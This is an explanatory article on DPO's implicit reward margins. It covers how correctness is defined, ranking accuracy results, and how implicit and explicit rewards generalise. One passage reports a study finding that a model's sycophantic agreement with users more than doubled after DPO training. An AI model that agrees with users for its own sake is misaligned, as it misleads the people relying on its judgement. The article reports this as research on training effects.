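# How often DPO's implicit reward margins are correct, and what wrong margins do to training

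## The implicit reward and what counts as a correct margin

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt and two answers, one labeled "preferred" (or "chosen") and the other "rejected". *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which first trains a separate model to score answers and then trains the language model to earn high scores. DPO instead computes the scores from the language model's own probabilities. Training is meant to increase the reward margin, which is the preferred answer's score minus the rejected answer's score.

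DPO is still in regular use. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models, describes a DPO stage meant to raise capability. *Ministral 3* (2026) reports using an online variant, which draws new answers from the model during training, as the last step for both its instruction-following and its reasoning models. However, according to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, developers who train reasoning models and agents on automatically checkable rewards often skip preference tuning.

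The DPO loss depends only on the margin, so it matters whether margins are correct. But researchers use "correct" in at least three senses, and the margin for a given pair can be correct in one sense and wrong in another. Distinguishing these senses requires some mathematics, starting with the procedure that DPO replaced.

### Reward models and RLHF

RLHF usually has three phases. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on good example answers. They then sample pairs of answers from that model, ask people which answer in each pair is better, and train a reward model on their choices. Finally, they train the fine-tuned model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

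Turning choices into scores requires an assumption about how scores produce choices. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each answer y to a prompt x a hidden score, the reward r(x, y), and makes the probability of a preference depend only on the gap between two scores:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scored response a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it a 95% chance. Adding the same constant to both scores doesn't change these probabilities, a property that DPO later uses.

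An explicit reward model is a network that outputs r directly. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual construction, which adds one linear layer on top of a language model's internal representation of the prompt and answer to output a single number. Training minimises −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)), averaged over the pairs. This ordinary classification loss is small when the model scores the preferred answer well above the rejected one.

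In the last phase the language model, now called the policy and written π, learns to maximise

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π_ref is the reference model, a frozen copy that is usually the policy's own starting checkpoint. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over answers that the policy produces. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they diverge. The penalty is needed because a reward model is only accurate on text similar to its training data, and without a penalty the policy will find answers that the reward model scores too highly. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty.

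*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that classic RLHF keeps four models in memory at once, while DPO keeps two.

### How DPO does without the reward model

The penalised objective has an exact solution, and researchers knew it before DPO. Lambert, in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a textbook chapter, goes through the algebra line by line. Maximising the objective is the same as minimising the policy's average of

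log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) − r(x, y)/β

Now define Z(x) as the sum, over every possible answer y, of π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). Dividing by Z(x) turns the reweighted reference model into a proper probability distribution, one that adds up to 1. The quantity to minimise then becomes the KL divergence between the policy and that distribution, minus log Z(x), which the policy cannot affect. A KL divergence is smallest, at zero, when its two distributions coincide. So the best policy is

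π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The best policy scales the reference model's probability for each answer up or down according to that answer's reward. This formula is of little practical use because Z(x) is a sum over every text the model could write.

Rafailov and colleagues read the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

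The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. The awkward term β log Z(x) depends on the prompt and not on the answer, so it is identical for both answers and disappears in the subtraction. What is left are probabilities that the two models can compute in one pass each. Putting the policy in training, π_θ, in the place of the unknown π* gives the DPO loss for one pair:

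loss = −log σ( β log[π_θ(preferred|x) / π_ref(preferred|x)] − β log[π_θ(rejected|x) / π_ref(rejected|x)] )

The DPO loss is the reward model's loss with the reward of each answer replaced by an implicit reward, β log(π_θ/π_ref). The expression inside σ is the reward margin. Lambert shows how to compute the loss in code from four summed log-probabilities, using subtractions and a log-sigmoid.

Regrouping the same four numbers makes the margin easier to interpret:

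margin = β × [(policy's log-probability gap) − (reference model's log-probability gap)]

Each gap is the log-probability of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one, and the reference model's gap is called the reference log-ratio. The margin therefore measures how far the policy has moved towards the preferred answer since training began, not how strongly it now favours that answer. At the first step the policy and the reference model are the same network, so every pair has a margin of zero, as *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) points out. The gradient weight, which scales each pair's update and shrinks as the margin grows, is one half at that step.

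Rafailov and colleagues show that two reward functions predict the same preferences and lead to the same best policy if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt, so dropping Z(x) does not change the preferences. However, it makes a single implicit reward hard to interpret. If an answer to one prompt has an implicit reward of 0.2 and an answer to another prompt has 0.5, the second answer is not necessarily better. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) writes out the prompt-only offset and shows that it cancels in the difference between two answers to the same prompt, which is why researchers mostly study margins rather than individual rewards.

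The derivation also assumes a policy flexible enough to reach the optimum. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) constructs a case where this assumption fails, with one prompt, three possible answers, and a policy with one adjustable parameter. The preferences follow the true rewards exactly as Bradley-Terry prescribes, but for some choices of how often each pair appears in the data, DPO makes the best answer less likely and a worse one more likely, and the average reward falls below its starting value. The derivation therefore does not guarantee that DPO will improve a policy. Language models have billions of parameters, however, so this example does not show how common the problem is in practice.

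### Three things that "correct" can mean

The metric practitioners see most often is reward accuracy, the share of pairs with a positive reward margin. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the documentation for a widely used training library, lists it as "rewards/accuracies" among the metrics logged during a run, next to the average margin, "rewards/margins". Razin and colleagues use the same measure on pairs held out from training, but they count a tie as half. At the first step every pair is a tie, so their definition gives 50%, while Hugging Face's, which requires the preferred answer's reward to be strictly higher, gives zero. A jump in Hugging Face's reward accuracy over the first few steps may therefore reflect little more than these initial ties breaking.

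Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, define ranking accuracy as the share of pairs in which the policy gives the preferred answer at least as high a probability as the rejected one. This measure does not use the reference model. They consider it more important in practice than the accuracy of the implicit reward margin, since users receive text sampled from the policy, not from a ratio of two models. They do not propose it as a measure of model quality.

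Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, base a theoretical criticism of DPO on the same distinction. They argue that DPO optimises an advantage relative to the reference model, and they define an "undesirable solution space" of policies that have improved on the reference model but still favour the rejected answer. They conclude that DPO is equivalent to RLHF only when the reference model is already good enough. The mathematics of this region is sound, but the contrast with RLHF is weaker than it looks. By their own formula, the best RLHF policy has a log-probability gap equal to the reference model's gap plus the reward difference divided by β. If the reference model favours the rejected answer strongly enough, that sum is negative, and they accept that RLHF then also prefers the rejected answer, as the optimal trade-off between reward and the penalty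 for departing from the reference model. A wrong ranking alone is therefore not evidence that training went wrong, since it may be the result of that penalty.

Both accuracies treat the label as correct, so neither measures whether the label matches what people prefer. Chen and colleagues define the preferred answer as the one that a majority of raters chose, but they note that the vast majority of datasets have a single rater or publish only the aggregate result. Such data don't show whether a preference was unanimous or held by a bare majority.

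In much current preference data, no person compared the answers. Lambert notes that most of the popular datasets now rely on a strong model to pick winners and losers, and that such judges have known biases, including toward longer answers and text resembling their own. Some datasets use no judge. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes 125,000 pairs in the Olmo 3 data whose preferred answer came from Qwen3-32B and whose rejected answer came from Qwen3-0.6B. These labels record only which answer the larger model wrote. That is a reasonable proxy for quality, but a policy could get every such margin right by picking up on the larger model's habits. The same paper reports a result consistent with this concern. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model's rate of sycophantic agreement, meaning agreement with the user for its own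 sake, more than doubled after the DPO stage, and training only on the pairs labelled by model size produced more of it than training only on pairs judged by a GPT model.

### Raw and per-token probabilities

Ranking accuracy depends heavily on how one accounts for answer length. An answer's log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens (words or pieces of words), none of which can be above zero. Longer answers therefore tend to have lower log-probabilities, however good they are. Chen and colleagues note that preferred answers are usually the longer ones, so comparing raw log-probabilities puts them at a disadvantage.

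The usual remedy is length normalisation, which means dividing each response's log-probability by its number of tokens and comparing the averages. This changed ranking accuracy by 11 to 14 percentage points for four tuned models that Chen and colleagues checked on one dataset. It isn't obvious which version to trust. The raw probability determines what the model writes. The per-token average removes an irrelevant penalty for length, but it is unclear how anyone would sample from it, so a good per-token ranking may not show up in the model's behaviour. Chen and colleagues report both, which seems right.

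This affects reward margins less, because subtracting the reference model's log-probability for the same answer removes most of the effect of length. Some of the effect remains, since small changes can add up over the tokens of a long answer, so Hugging Face's library offers a version of the loss, "sigmoid_norm", that normalises by token count.

### One pair worked through

Suppose the preferred answer in a pair has 60 tokens and the rejected answer has 40. The reference model gives them log-probabilities of −120 and −100. After some training, the policy gives them −118 and −101. β is 0.1, the starting value AWS recommends for fine-tuning its Nova models with DPO.

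| | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Preferred minus rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | 60 | 40 | |
| Reference log-probability | −120 | −100 | −20 |
| Policy log-probability | −118 | −101 | −17 |
| Implicit reward (β = 0.1) | +0.2 | −0.1 | +0.3 |
| Reference log-probability per token | −2.00 | −2.50 | +0.50 |
| Policy log-probability per token | −1.97 | −2.53 | +0.56 |

The preferred answer's log-probability has risen by 2 and the rejected answer's has fallen by 1. Multiplying by β = 0.1 gives implicit rewards of +0.2 and −0.1, so the reward margin is +0.3. The pair counts as correct for reward accuracy, and its loss has dropped from 0.69 to 0.55.

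The raw ranking is still wrong. The policy's log-probability gap is −17, which makes the rejected answer about 24 million times more probable than the preferred one, down from about 485 million times before training. The pair is in the region that Yang and colleagues call undesirable, where the gap is better than the reference model's but still negative.

The per-token ranking is right, but it was already right before training, at −2.00 against −2.50, so DPO didn't cause it. For this pair, training changed the reward margin from a tie to a win and left both rankings as they were under the reference model.

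For the policy to rank the preferred answer higher by raw probability, the log-probability gap must rise by more than 20 from its starting point, which at β = 0.1 means a reward margin above 2.0. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a margin of 2.0 corresponds to 88% of people choosing the preferred answer. If the true share is 75%, even a policy that solved the penalised objective perfectly would still give the rejected answer the higher raw probability.

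A log-probability of −101 means that the policy would write that exact text less than once in 10⁴³ attempts, so in practice neither answer will ever appear word for word. The ranking of two particular texts matters only to the extent that it reflects which kind of answer the model is more likely to give, and when the texts differ by 20 tokens, much of the raw gap comes from length. This is a reason to interpret a low raw ranking accuracy with some care, though not to ignore it.

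Normalising for length can also change the sign of the reward margin. Suppose training had instead raised the log-probabilities of both answers, the preferred one from −120 to −115 and the rejected one from −100 to −96. The ordinary margin is 0.1 × (5 − 4) = +0.1, which is correct. Per token, the preferred answer has gained 5/60, or 0.083, and the rejected answer 4/40, or 0.100, so the normalised margin is negative. "Reward accuracy" may therefore measure different things in two training runs if only one of them uses a normalised loss.

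### The right sign and the right size

A margin of +0.3 has the right sign, but neither kind of accuracy measures whether 0.3 is the right amount.

The size of a margin is hard to interpret partly because it depends on β. With the same log-probabilities, the margin would be 1.5 at β = 0.5 and 0.03 at β = 0.01, although the sign and the policy would be the same. Kruzhilov (2026) points out in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* that the loss depends on β and the log-probability gap only through their product. The paper shows training runs with nearly identical loss curves whose policies ended up at distances from the reference model that differed several-fold. Average margins are also hard to compare across runs with different values of β.

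The data also don't determine how large the margin should be, because an ordinary preference pair records only which answer won. Under Bradley-Terry, a margin of 0.3 corresponds to a prediction that 57% of people would choose the preferred answer. If the true figure is 60%, the margin should be 0.41, so 0.3 is close. If it is 95%, the margin should be 2.94, and 0.3 is about a tenth of that. With only a label for the winner, the loss on a single pair keeps falling as the margin grows, so no finite margin minimizes it. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* notes that ordinary DPO uses the direction of a preference and ignores its strength.

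*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that getting the sign of more margins right doesn't guarantee more accurate sizes. The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3b, a 3-billion-parameter model, on UltraFeedback, a dataset in which language models have scored the answers. This let them compare each implicit margin with the gap between the two answers' scores. They tried two versions of a DPO variant that learns from judgements about which of two preferences is stronger. The versions differed only in how the researchers sampled those judgements. One version reached the highest reward accuracy on test pairs, about 8 percentage points above the nearest baseline. The other was less accurate, but its margins tracked the score gaps more closely and it generated better answers. The scores are an imperfect yardstick because they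 came from language models, not people.

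## How often trained models rank the preferred answer higher

In 2024 Chen and colleagues measured the ranking accuracy of 14 open language models, all small by current standards. Ten had no preference tuning. Some of these were only pretrained, such as GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, and others had also been fine-tuned on example answers. The remaining four were preference-tuned: Zephyr 7B and Tulu 2 7B with DPO, and Llama 2 7B Chat and Gemma 7B IT with RLHF.

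The team drew 1,000 random examples from each of six preference datasets and computed both raw and per-token rankings. At that sample size, a result near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so a difference of one or two points between models may be noise. The table gives the range across the four preference-tuned models and includes GPT-2, an untuned model from 2019, for comparison.

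| Dataset | Source of the preference | Tuned models, per token | Tuned models, raw | GPT-2, per token | GPT-2, raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (test pairs) | Crowdworkers | 50.9–52.5% | 46.1–46.7% | 49.9% | 46.0% |
| AlpacaFarm (without ties) | Several human raters per pair | 53.4–55.6% | 39.1–42.1% | 50.2% | 40.2% |
| Stanford Human Preferences (test pairs) | Reddit votes and timing | 42.5–45.3% | 23.1–24.2% | 40.6% | 23.9% |
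| Synthetic Instruct GPT-J | Synthetic pairs | 56.6–95.1% | 75.4–79.6% | 81.5% | 65.9% |
| StackExchange (exact order) | Votes and accepted answers | 32.1–33.0% | 12.8–22.3% | 29.5% | 21.0% |
| UltraFeedback (exact order) | GPT-4 | 2.5–3.5% | 1.2–1.8% | 2.1% | 1.4% |

Chen and colleagues found that most preference-tuned models rank the preferred answer higher in fewer than 60% of pairs on common datasets. The exception is Synthetic Instruct, where three of the four models exceed 94% when measured per token. But GPT-2 reaches 82% on that dataset without preference tuning, so the pairs there are probably just easy.

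UltraFeedback and StackExchange have several answers per prompt, and a model was counted as correct only if it ranked all of them in the right order, so the UltraFeedback figures look worse than they are. Four answers can be ordered in 24 ways, so guessing would succeed on 4.2% of UltraFeedback prompts, compared with 50% if there were only two answers. The models still score below 4.2%. Ties in GPT-4's scores may be part of the reason, since a strict order can't match a tie.

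Answer length probably explains most of the raw results, because the raw measure penalizes longer answers for every language model. On HH-RLHF, AlpacaFarm and Stanford Human Preferences, GPT-2's raw accuracy is within two points of every tuned model's, including Llama 2 Chat's, so raw accuracy is weak evidence of what a model learned from preferences.

Per-token accuracy can depend on which split is used. GPT-2, which is older than the Stanford Human Preferences dataset and was not trained on it, scores 57% on the training pairs and 41% on the test pairs. The difference is about ten times the standard error, so it must come from the make-up of the two splits. A score below 50% on one split is therefore weak evidence that a model has the wrong preferences.

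Comparing the same model before and after DPO avoids much of this, because the pairs and their lengths stay the same. Chen and colleagues report results for the checkpoints from which Zephyr and Tulu 2 began DPO. On HH-RLHF test pairs, per-token accuracy went from 49.5% to 50.9% for Zephyr and from 51.8% to 51.4% for Tulu 2. On AlpacaFarm, one model gained 0.2 points and the other lost 0.2. DPO hardly changed how these two models rank answer pairs from other sources, as neither model's accuracy changed by more than 1.5 points on any of the four pairwise datasets.

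### The accuracy a perfect optimiser would reach

Even a perfectly trained policy would misrank some pairs because of the penalty for departing from the reference model. Chen and colleagues calculate how many. Dividing the optimal policy's formula for the preferred answer by its formula for the rejected answer cancels the normalizing term Z(x). Taking logarithms then gives the log-probability gap between the two answers, which equals the reference model's log-ratio plus the reward difference divided by β.

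Under the Bradley-Terry model, if a share α of people choose the preferred answer, the reward difference is log(α / (1 − α)), so

best policy's log-probability gap = reference log-ratio + (1/β) · log(α / (1 − α))

The best policy ranks a pair correctly when this sum is above zero, and the idealised ranking accuracy is the share of pairs it ranks correctly. Suppose three of four raters choose the preferred answer. Then log(0.75/0.25) is about 1.1, and at β = 0.1 the second term adds about 11 to the reference log-ratio. That is enough for the policy to rank a pair correctly if its reference log-ratio is −10, but not if it is −20, as in the pair worked through earlier.

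The calculation requires α, so Chen and colleagues used AlpacaFarm, where four raters voted on each pair. They didn't know the β used to train every model, so they tried five values from 0.01 to 10. A smaller β always makes the second term larger, so the median idealised accuracy across the five values is the one at the middle value, β = 1.

| Model | Per token, measured | Per token, idealised (median) | Raw, measured | Raw, idealised (median) |
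|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B DPO | 54% | 98% | 42% | 99% |
| Tulu 2 DPO 7B | 53% | 97% | 42% | 99% |
| Gemma 7B IT | 54% | 73% | 40% | 93% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 53% | 97% | 40% | 99% |

The measured accuracies are 19 to 59 points below the idealised ones, a difference Chen and colleagues call the alignment gap. The measured values for Gemma 7B IT appear to be a mistake, because they match those for the untuned Gemma 7B in the paper's full results. The tuned model's values there are slightly different, at 55.6% per token and 39.1% raw.

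The idealised values are a bigger worry, and there are several reasons to think they are too high. One is that four votes are too few to estimate α well. If 60% of people prefer an answer, four raters will all choose it about 13% of the time. Chen and colleagues treat a unanimous vote as 99.9% agreement, since 100% would make the formula infinite. At β = 0.1, that value adds 69 to the log-probability gap, whereas the true share of 60% would add only 4. Agreement near 99.9% is unlikely to be typical of preference data. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), a study of preference datasets, cites human agreement of 59–68% for UltraFeedback.

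The per-token version also adds the full correction for a whole answer to a reference gap measured per token, which is usually a fraction of 1. Almost any positive correction of that size is enough to rank the preferred answer higher. This calculation would be right for a loss that divides log-probabilities by length, but standard DPO and RLHF don't do this.

Some of the raw values are also hard to reproduce by hand. At β = 10, even a unanimous vote adds only 0.7 to the gap, so the idealised accuracy should be close to the reference model's own. Yet Zephyr's starting checkpoint ranks 41.5% of the pairs correctly by raw probability, while its lowest idealised accuracy is 90%. Both figures can be right only if nearly half of all pairs have a raw gap between −0.7 and zero. That seems implausible, because differences in answer length can easily produce gaps of 20 or more.

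A gap probably remains at the values of β that people use, but 59 points is not a reliable estimate of its size. This problem doesn't affect the measured accuracies.

### How many rankings DPO corrects

The released models may never have trained on the pairs in these tests, so their low scores could reflect poor generalisation. Chen and colleagues therefore trained their own models with DPO on HH-RLHF and checked how those models ranked the training pairs. They used GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B, with three random seeds for each. In each run, supervised fine-tuning produced the reference model, and DPO then made five passes over the data, or one for Llama 2 to save compute.

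One study tracked 1,000 pairs during training, grouping them by whether the reference model had ranked each pair correctly and whether the policy now did. The loss fell and the reward margins rose in every group except the pairs that the reference model had ranked correctly and the policy now misranked. But at the point of lowest validation loss, the policy had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model had misranked. Most of the growth in margins came from pairs that were already ranked correctly.

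The 10% figure comes from one seed of Pythia 2.8B. Chen and colleagues plot the other eight runs and report that the main result holds across them, but all nine runs used the same dataset.

The pretrained Pythia 2.8B ranks about 47% of HH-RLHF training pairs correctly, and Chen and colleagues found that fine-tuning on preferred answers doesn't raise ranking accuracy much. So roughly 530 of the 1,000 pairs would start out ranked incorrectly. Correcting fewer than 53 of them raises accuracy by at most about 5 percentage points, and the pairs that went from right to wrong reduce that gain.

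DPO can correct more rankings than this. In the same experiments, accuracy improved substantially with further training, but only long after validation loss began to rise. Yang and colleagues note that the loss always decreases as the policy's log-probability gap grows, even if the reference model favours the rejected answer, so training keeps pushing towards the correct ranking. The low count therefore describes a policy at the point where a sensible developer would stop, and training further to correct more rankings would cause overfitting. Chen and colleagues also derive how low the loss on a pair must go before its ranking flips, a threshold that depends on the reference log-ratio.

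The experiment counted flips by raw probability, so length matters here too. One pair that Chen and colleagues list as hard to learn comes from a conversation about VPN services, in which the user has just decided to look the service up on a review site. The preferred answer is a long paragraph of advice on comparing VPN providers, and the rejected answer is "You're welcome." Any competent language model will give a stock two-word reply a higher probability than one particular paragraph. The reference log-ratio is −457.6, so correcting the ranking at β = 0.1 would take a reward margin of almost 46. It isn't clear that the ranking should be corrected, or even that the label is right.

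Training moved the policy towards the rejected reply in this pair. The pair's average loss rose from 0.69 at the start to 3.05 at the best checkpoint, and a loss of 3.05 corresponds to a margin of about −3.

Chen and colleagues found that hard pairs were generally much longer than easy ones, and that in most easy pairs the preferred answer was clearly better. Some of the 90% that never flipped are therefore pairs like the VPN one, where the failure matters little, but we can't tell from the experiment how many.

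Higher ranking accuracy does not necessarily mean a better model. Chen and colleagues point out that a model could become very good at classifying preference pairs and still write poor text. In their runs, ranking accuracy kept rising after the win rate had begun to fall.

### Correct margins with incorrect rankings

*SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) compares how a DPO-trained model's implicit reward and its per-token probability rank the two answers in each UltraFeedback pair the model was trained on. The comparison motivates the paper's method, also called SimPO, a variant of DPO that drops the reference model and uses the average log-probability per token, multiplied by β, as the reward.

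Among the pairs with a positive reward margin, almost half had a lower per-token probability for the preferred answer, about what a coin flip would give. In this run, then, a correct margin barely predicted which answer the policy itself ranked higher. Poor generalisation can't explain this, since these were training pairs, and neither can the simple penalty on long answers, since averaging over tokens removes it.

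The two teams disagree about which ranking matters. Meng and colleagues argue that the per-token average approximately guides generation, and note that it is commonly used to rank candidates in beam search, a method that keeps several candidate texts and picks among them. Chen and colleagues raised doubts about per-token rankings, and for ordinary chat use those doubts seem closer to the truth. Sampling one token at a time doesn't involve comparing finished answers, so neither ranking is a direct guide to what a model writes.

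SimPO removes the mismatch by definition, because its reward and its per-token ranking are the same quantity, but both may still disagree with the label.

### Newer models

More recent results are mixed, partly because researchers measure different things. *AMaPO* (Deng, Feng and Lei, 2025) tested four DPO-trained versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. On UltraFeedback pairs similar to the training data, the models ranked the preferred answer higher 65% to 82% of the time, well above any of Chen and colleagues' results for human-labelled pairs.

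It is unclear which score Deng and colleagues used to calculate these figures. They define ranking accuracy by raw probability, but then treat a length-normalised score as equivalent, and the two can disagree when the answers differ in length. Their general training settings follow SimPO's, yet their DPO-trained Mistral base model ranks 70% of UltraFeedback pairs correctly, where Meng and colleagues found about 50%, so either the pairs or the scores must differ. Deng and colleagues also give no UltraFeedback accuracy for the models before DPO, so we can't tell how much of the 65–82% is due to training.

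Their results on RM-Bench, a test built around subtle differences in quality, are more informative. The DPO models averaged 53–56% on this test and ranked answers mostly by style. They ranked 90–92% of pairs correctly when the better answer also had the better style, but only 13–19% when it had the worse style. A model that ranked by style alone would score 100% and 0% on those pairs, and 50% on pairs of equal style, where these models scored 55–59%.

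Haldar, Xing and Song (2026), in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, measured per-token rankings in Qwen2.5 models before and after training with PL-DPO, a form of DPO that learns from a whole ranking at once. For each prompt, an explicit reward model ranked five answers from generators of varying strength. The team kept only prompts on which the reward model's scores were clearly separated, so these pairs should be easier than most.

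| Model | Pairs correct before | Pairs correct after PL-DPO | All five in order, before | All five in order, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 48.6% | 52.2% | 1.4% | 2.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.9% | 68.5% | 3.0% | 4.4% |

The 7-billion-parameter model's 68% is well above the other per-token results here, but preference training added only 0.6 points. The score may also overstate how well the model distinguishes between answers. One of the five answers came from a much weaker generator, and before filtering that answer ranked last on 80% of prompts. A model that always identified the worst answer and guessed the order of the rest would get 70% of pairs right and put all five in order 4.2% of the time, which is very close to the 7B model's results. The 7B model was somewhat better at finding the best answer, picking it 30% of the time after training, compared with the 25% expected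 from that strategy.

The exact-order columns also help interpret the UltraFeedback scores from 2024, because a model can rank two thirds of pairs correctly and still put the whole list in order for only about one prompt in 25.

PL-DPO's effect may have been small partly because the training run was small, with one pass over 1,675 prompts. Larger gains were possible on the same prompts, though. Haldar and colleagues' own losses raised the 1.5B model to as much as 56.6% and the 7B model to 70.0%. For the 1.5B model, that was a gain of 8 points, compared with 3.6 for PL-DPO. On both models, the policy's full ordering correlated slightly less well with the reward model's after ordinary pairwise DPO than after PL-DPO. None of these losses came close to closing the 19-point gap between the two models before training.

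## How accurate the implicit reward is on unseen pairs

DPO trains the reward margin rather than the policy's own ranking, so the implicit reward could judge new answers well even though the policy's ranking is often wrong. Reward accuracy on held-out pairs measures this, but it is hard to interpret on its own. An accuracy of 65% may be close to the best possible if people disagree about a third of the pairs, and 90% may be easy to reach if every rejected answer came from a much weaker model. An explicit reward model trained on the same pairs is a good comparison, because noisy labels and easy pairs affect its accuracy too.

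### From held-out pairs to other datasets

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, made this comparison by training Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B each with DPO and, separately, as an explicit reward model. The training pairs came from UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labelled, or from HH-RLHF or Chatbot Arena, which people labelled. Arena is a website where users chat with two models at once and pick the better one. The team ran every combination with three random seeds.

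They then tested each model on held-out pairs from its training dataset and on five other datasets: the two that the model hadn't trained on, plus Nectar (chat answers labelled by GPT-4), WebGPT (answers to questions from a Reddit forum) and a set of summaries that people had compared. The table gives mean accuracies, and chance is 50% throughout.

| Model | Training data | Held-out pairs, implicit | Held-out pairs, explicit | Other datasets, implicit | Other datasets, explicit |
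|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | Arena | 74.6% | 75.3% | 59.2% | 62.2% |
| Gemma 2B | HH-RLHF | 70.8% | 70.8% | 59.7% | 64.1% |
| Gemma 2B | UltraFeedback | 74.8% | 77.5% | 62.0% | 65.6% |
| Gemma 7B | Arena | 81.2% | 79.1% | 64.3% | 65.3% |
| Gemma 7B | HH-RLHF | 75.3% | 71.7% | 66.3% | 68.3% |
| Gemma 7B | UltraFeedback | 79.9% | 82.5% | 67.7% | 69.0% |
| Mistral 7B | Arena | 81.1% | 78.8% | 62.6% | 64.6% |
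| Mistral 7B | HH-RLHF | 70.7% | 72.3% | 63.2% | 68.1% |
| Mistral 7B | UltraFeedback | 81.7% | 81.6% | 66.4% | 69.2% |

On held-out pairs, the implicit and explicit rewards were about equally accurate. Across the nine rows, the implicit reward averaged 76.7% and the explicit reward 76.6%, and the explicit model was more accurate in 52% of runs. On the other datasets, the explicit model was more accurate in every row and in over 90% of runs, averaging 66.3% against 63.5% for the implicit reward.

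The pattern is clearest in Gemma 7B trained on HH-RLHF. Its implicit reward was 3.6 points more accurate than the explicit model on held-out HH-RLHF pairs but 2 points less accurate elsewhere. DPO apparently learned something that helped only on HH-RLHF.

Still, changing the dataset reduced accuracy far more than choosing the wrong kind of reward. On other datasets, the implicit reward's accuracy fell by about 13 points on average, and the explicit model's fell by about 10. A held-out accuracy of 80% therefore overestimates how well either will do on new data.

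The 90% figure seems to refer to averages over the five other datasets. The explicit model's lead was less consistent on individual datasets. In the per-dataset results that Lin and colleagues list for Gemma 2B, the implicit reward was ahead in 4 of the 15 comparisons, by at most 1.3 points. It trailed by the most, about 5 points, when the model was trained on HH-RLHF and tested on Nectar (64.0% against 68.9%). The averages of these results differ slightly from those in the table, so they may come from fewer runs.

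A new dataset usually brings new prompts, answers from different models, and different labellers, any of which could lower accuracy. To test the first two separately, Lin and colleagues ran two further experiments on Gemma 2B. In one, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, with the same labellers judging both. In the other, they kept the UltraFeedback prompts but generated new answers with two versions of Llama 3 8B, and GPT-4 labelled the new pairs by the original procedure. The explicit reward model was more accurate in both experiments, so different labellers don't fully explain the implicit reward's weakness. Razin and colleagues later tested rewording separately from changes of domain and found that the two affect the implicit reward differently.

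### A replication on summaries

*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) reproduced a 2020 OpenAI project that trained models to summarise Reddit posts. It also compared the two kinds of reward on Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. Both kinds were trained for one pass over the same 92,858 pairs, in the same order and with the same learning rate. β was 0.05.

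The explicit models reached validation accuracies of 62.8%, 66.9% and 68.9%, from the smallest model to the largest. DPO's accuracy was lower at all three sizes and across four random seeds. Huang and colleagues show DPO's accuracies only in a chart.

This result comes from a validation set that differs from an ordinary held-out split, so it may not contradict the level scores that Lin and colleagues found on held-out pairs. The summaries in each pair came from various models and other sources. The training data contain 47 pairings of these sources and the validation data contain 241, so many validation pairs compare kinds of summary that the model never saw compared in training. Huang and colleagues describe the set as a test of generalisation. The result therefore fits the pattern of a deficit appearing when the answers change.

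They suggest three possible causes. An explicit reward model's loss depends on a single score computed at the end of the answer, while DPO's loss depends on the probability of every token. DPO's loss also includes β. Finally, adjusting one linear layer can change an explicit model's scores a lot, whereas DPO has to change the probabilities of many tokens to get the same effect. They didn't test these explanations separately.

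The same settings also may not suit both methods equally well. When Lin and colleagues searched for the best settings, they chose a learning rate for DPO that was a fifth of the explicit model's, and two passes over the data instead of one. But poor tuning is unlikely to be the full explanation, because in the same search on Gemma 7B, DPO with one pass and the higher learning rate came within half a point of its best result.

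### RewardBench

Public benchmarks cover many more models, but most compare models that differ in much more than the kind of reward. *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) introduced RewardBench, a set of just under 3,000 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer that people had checked. It has four main sections: Chat has mostly easy pairs, Chat Hard has trick questions and near-misses, Safety covers when a model should refuse, and Reasoning has correct maths and code alongside faulty versions. A fifth section, Prior Sets, draws on the test data of four older preference datasets.

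| Model | Kind of reward | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Prior Sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StableLM 2 12B Chat | Implicit | 96.6% | 55.5% | 82.6% | 89.4% | 48.4% |
| Tulu 2 DPO 70B | Implicit | 97.5% | 60.5% | 83.9% | 74.1% | 52.8% |
| Tulu 2 DPO 7B | Implicit | 97.5% | 56.1% | 73.3% | 71.8% | 47.7% |
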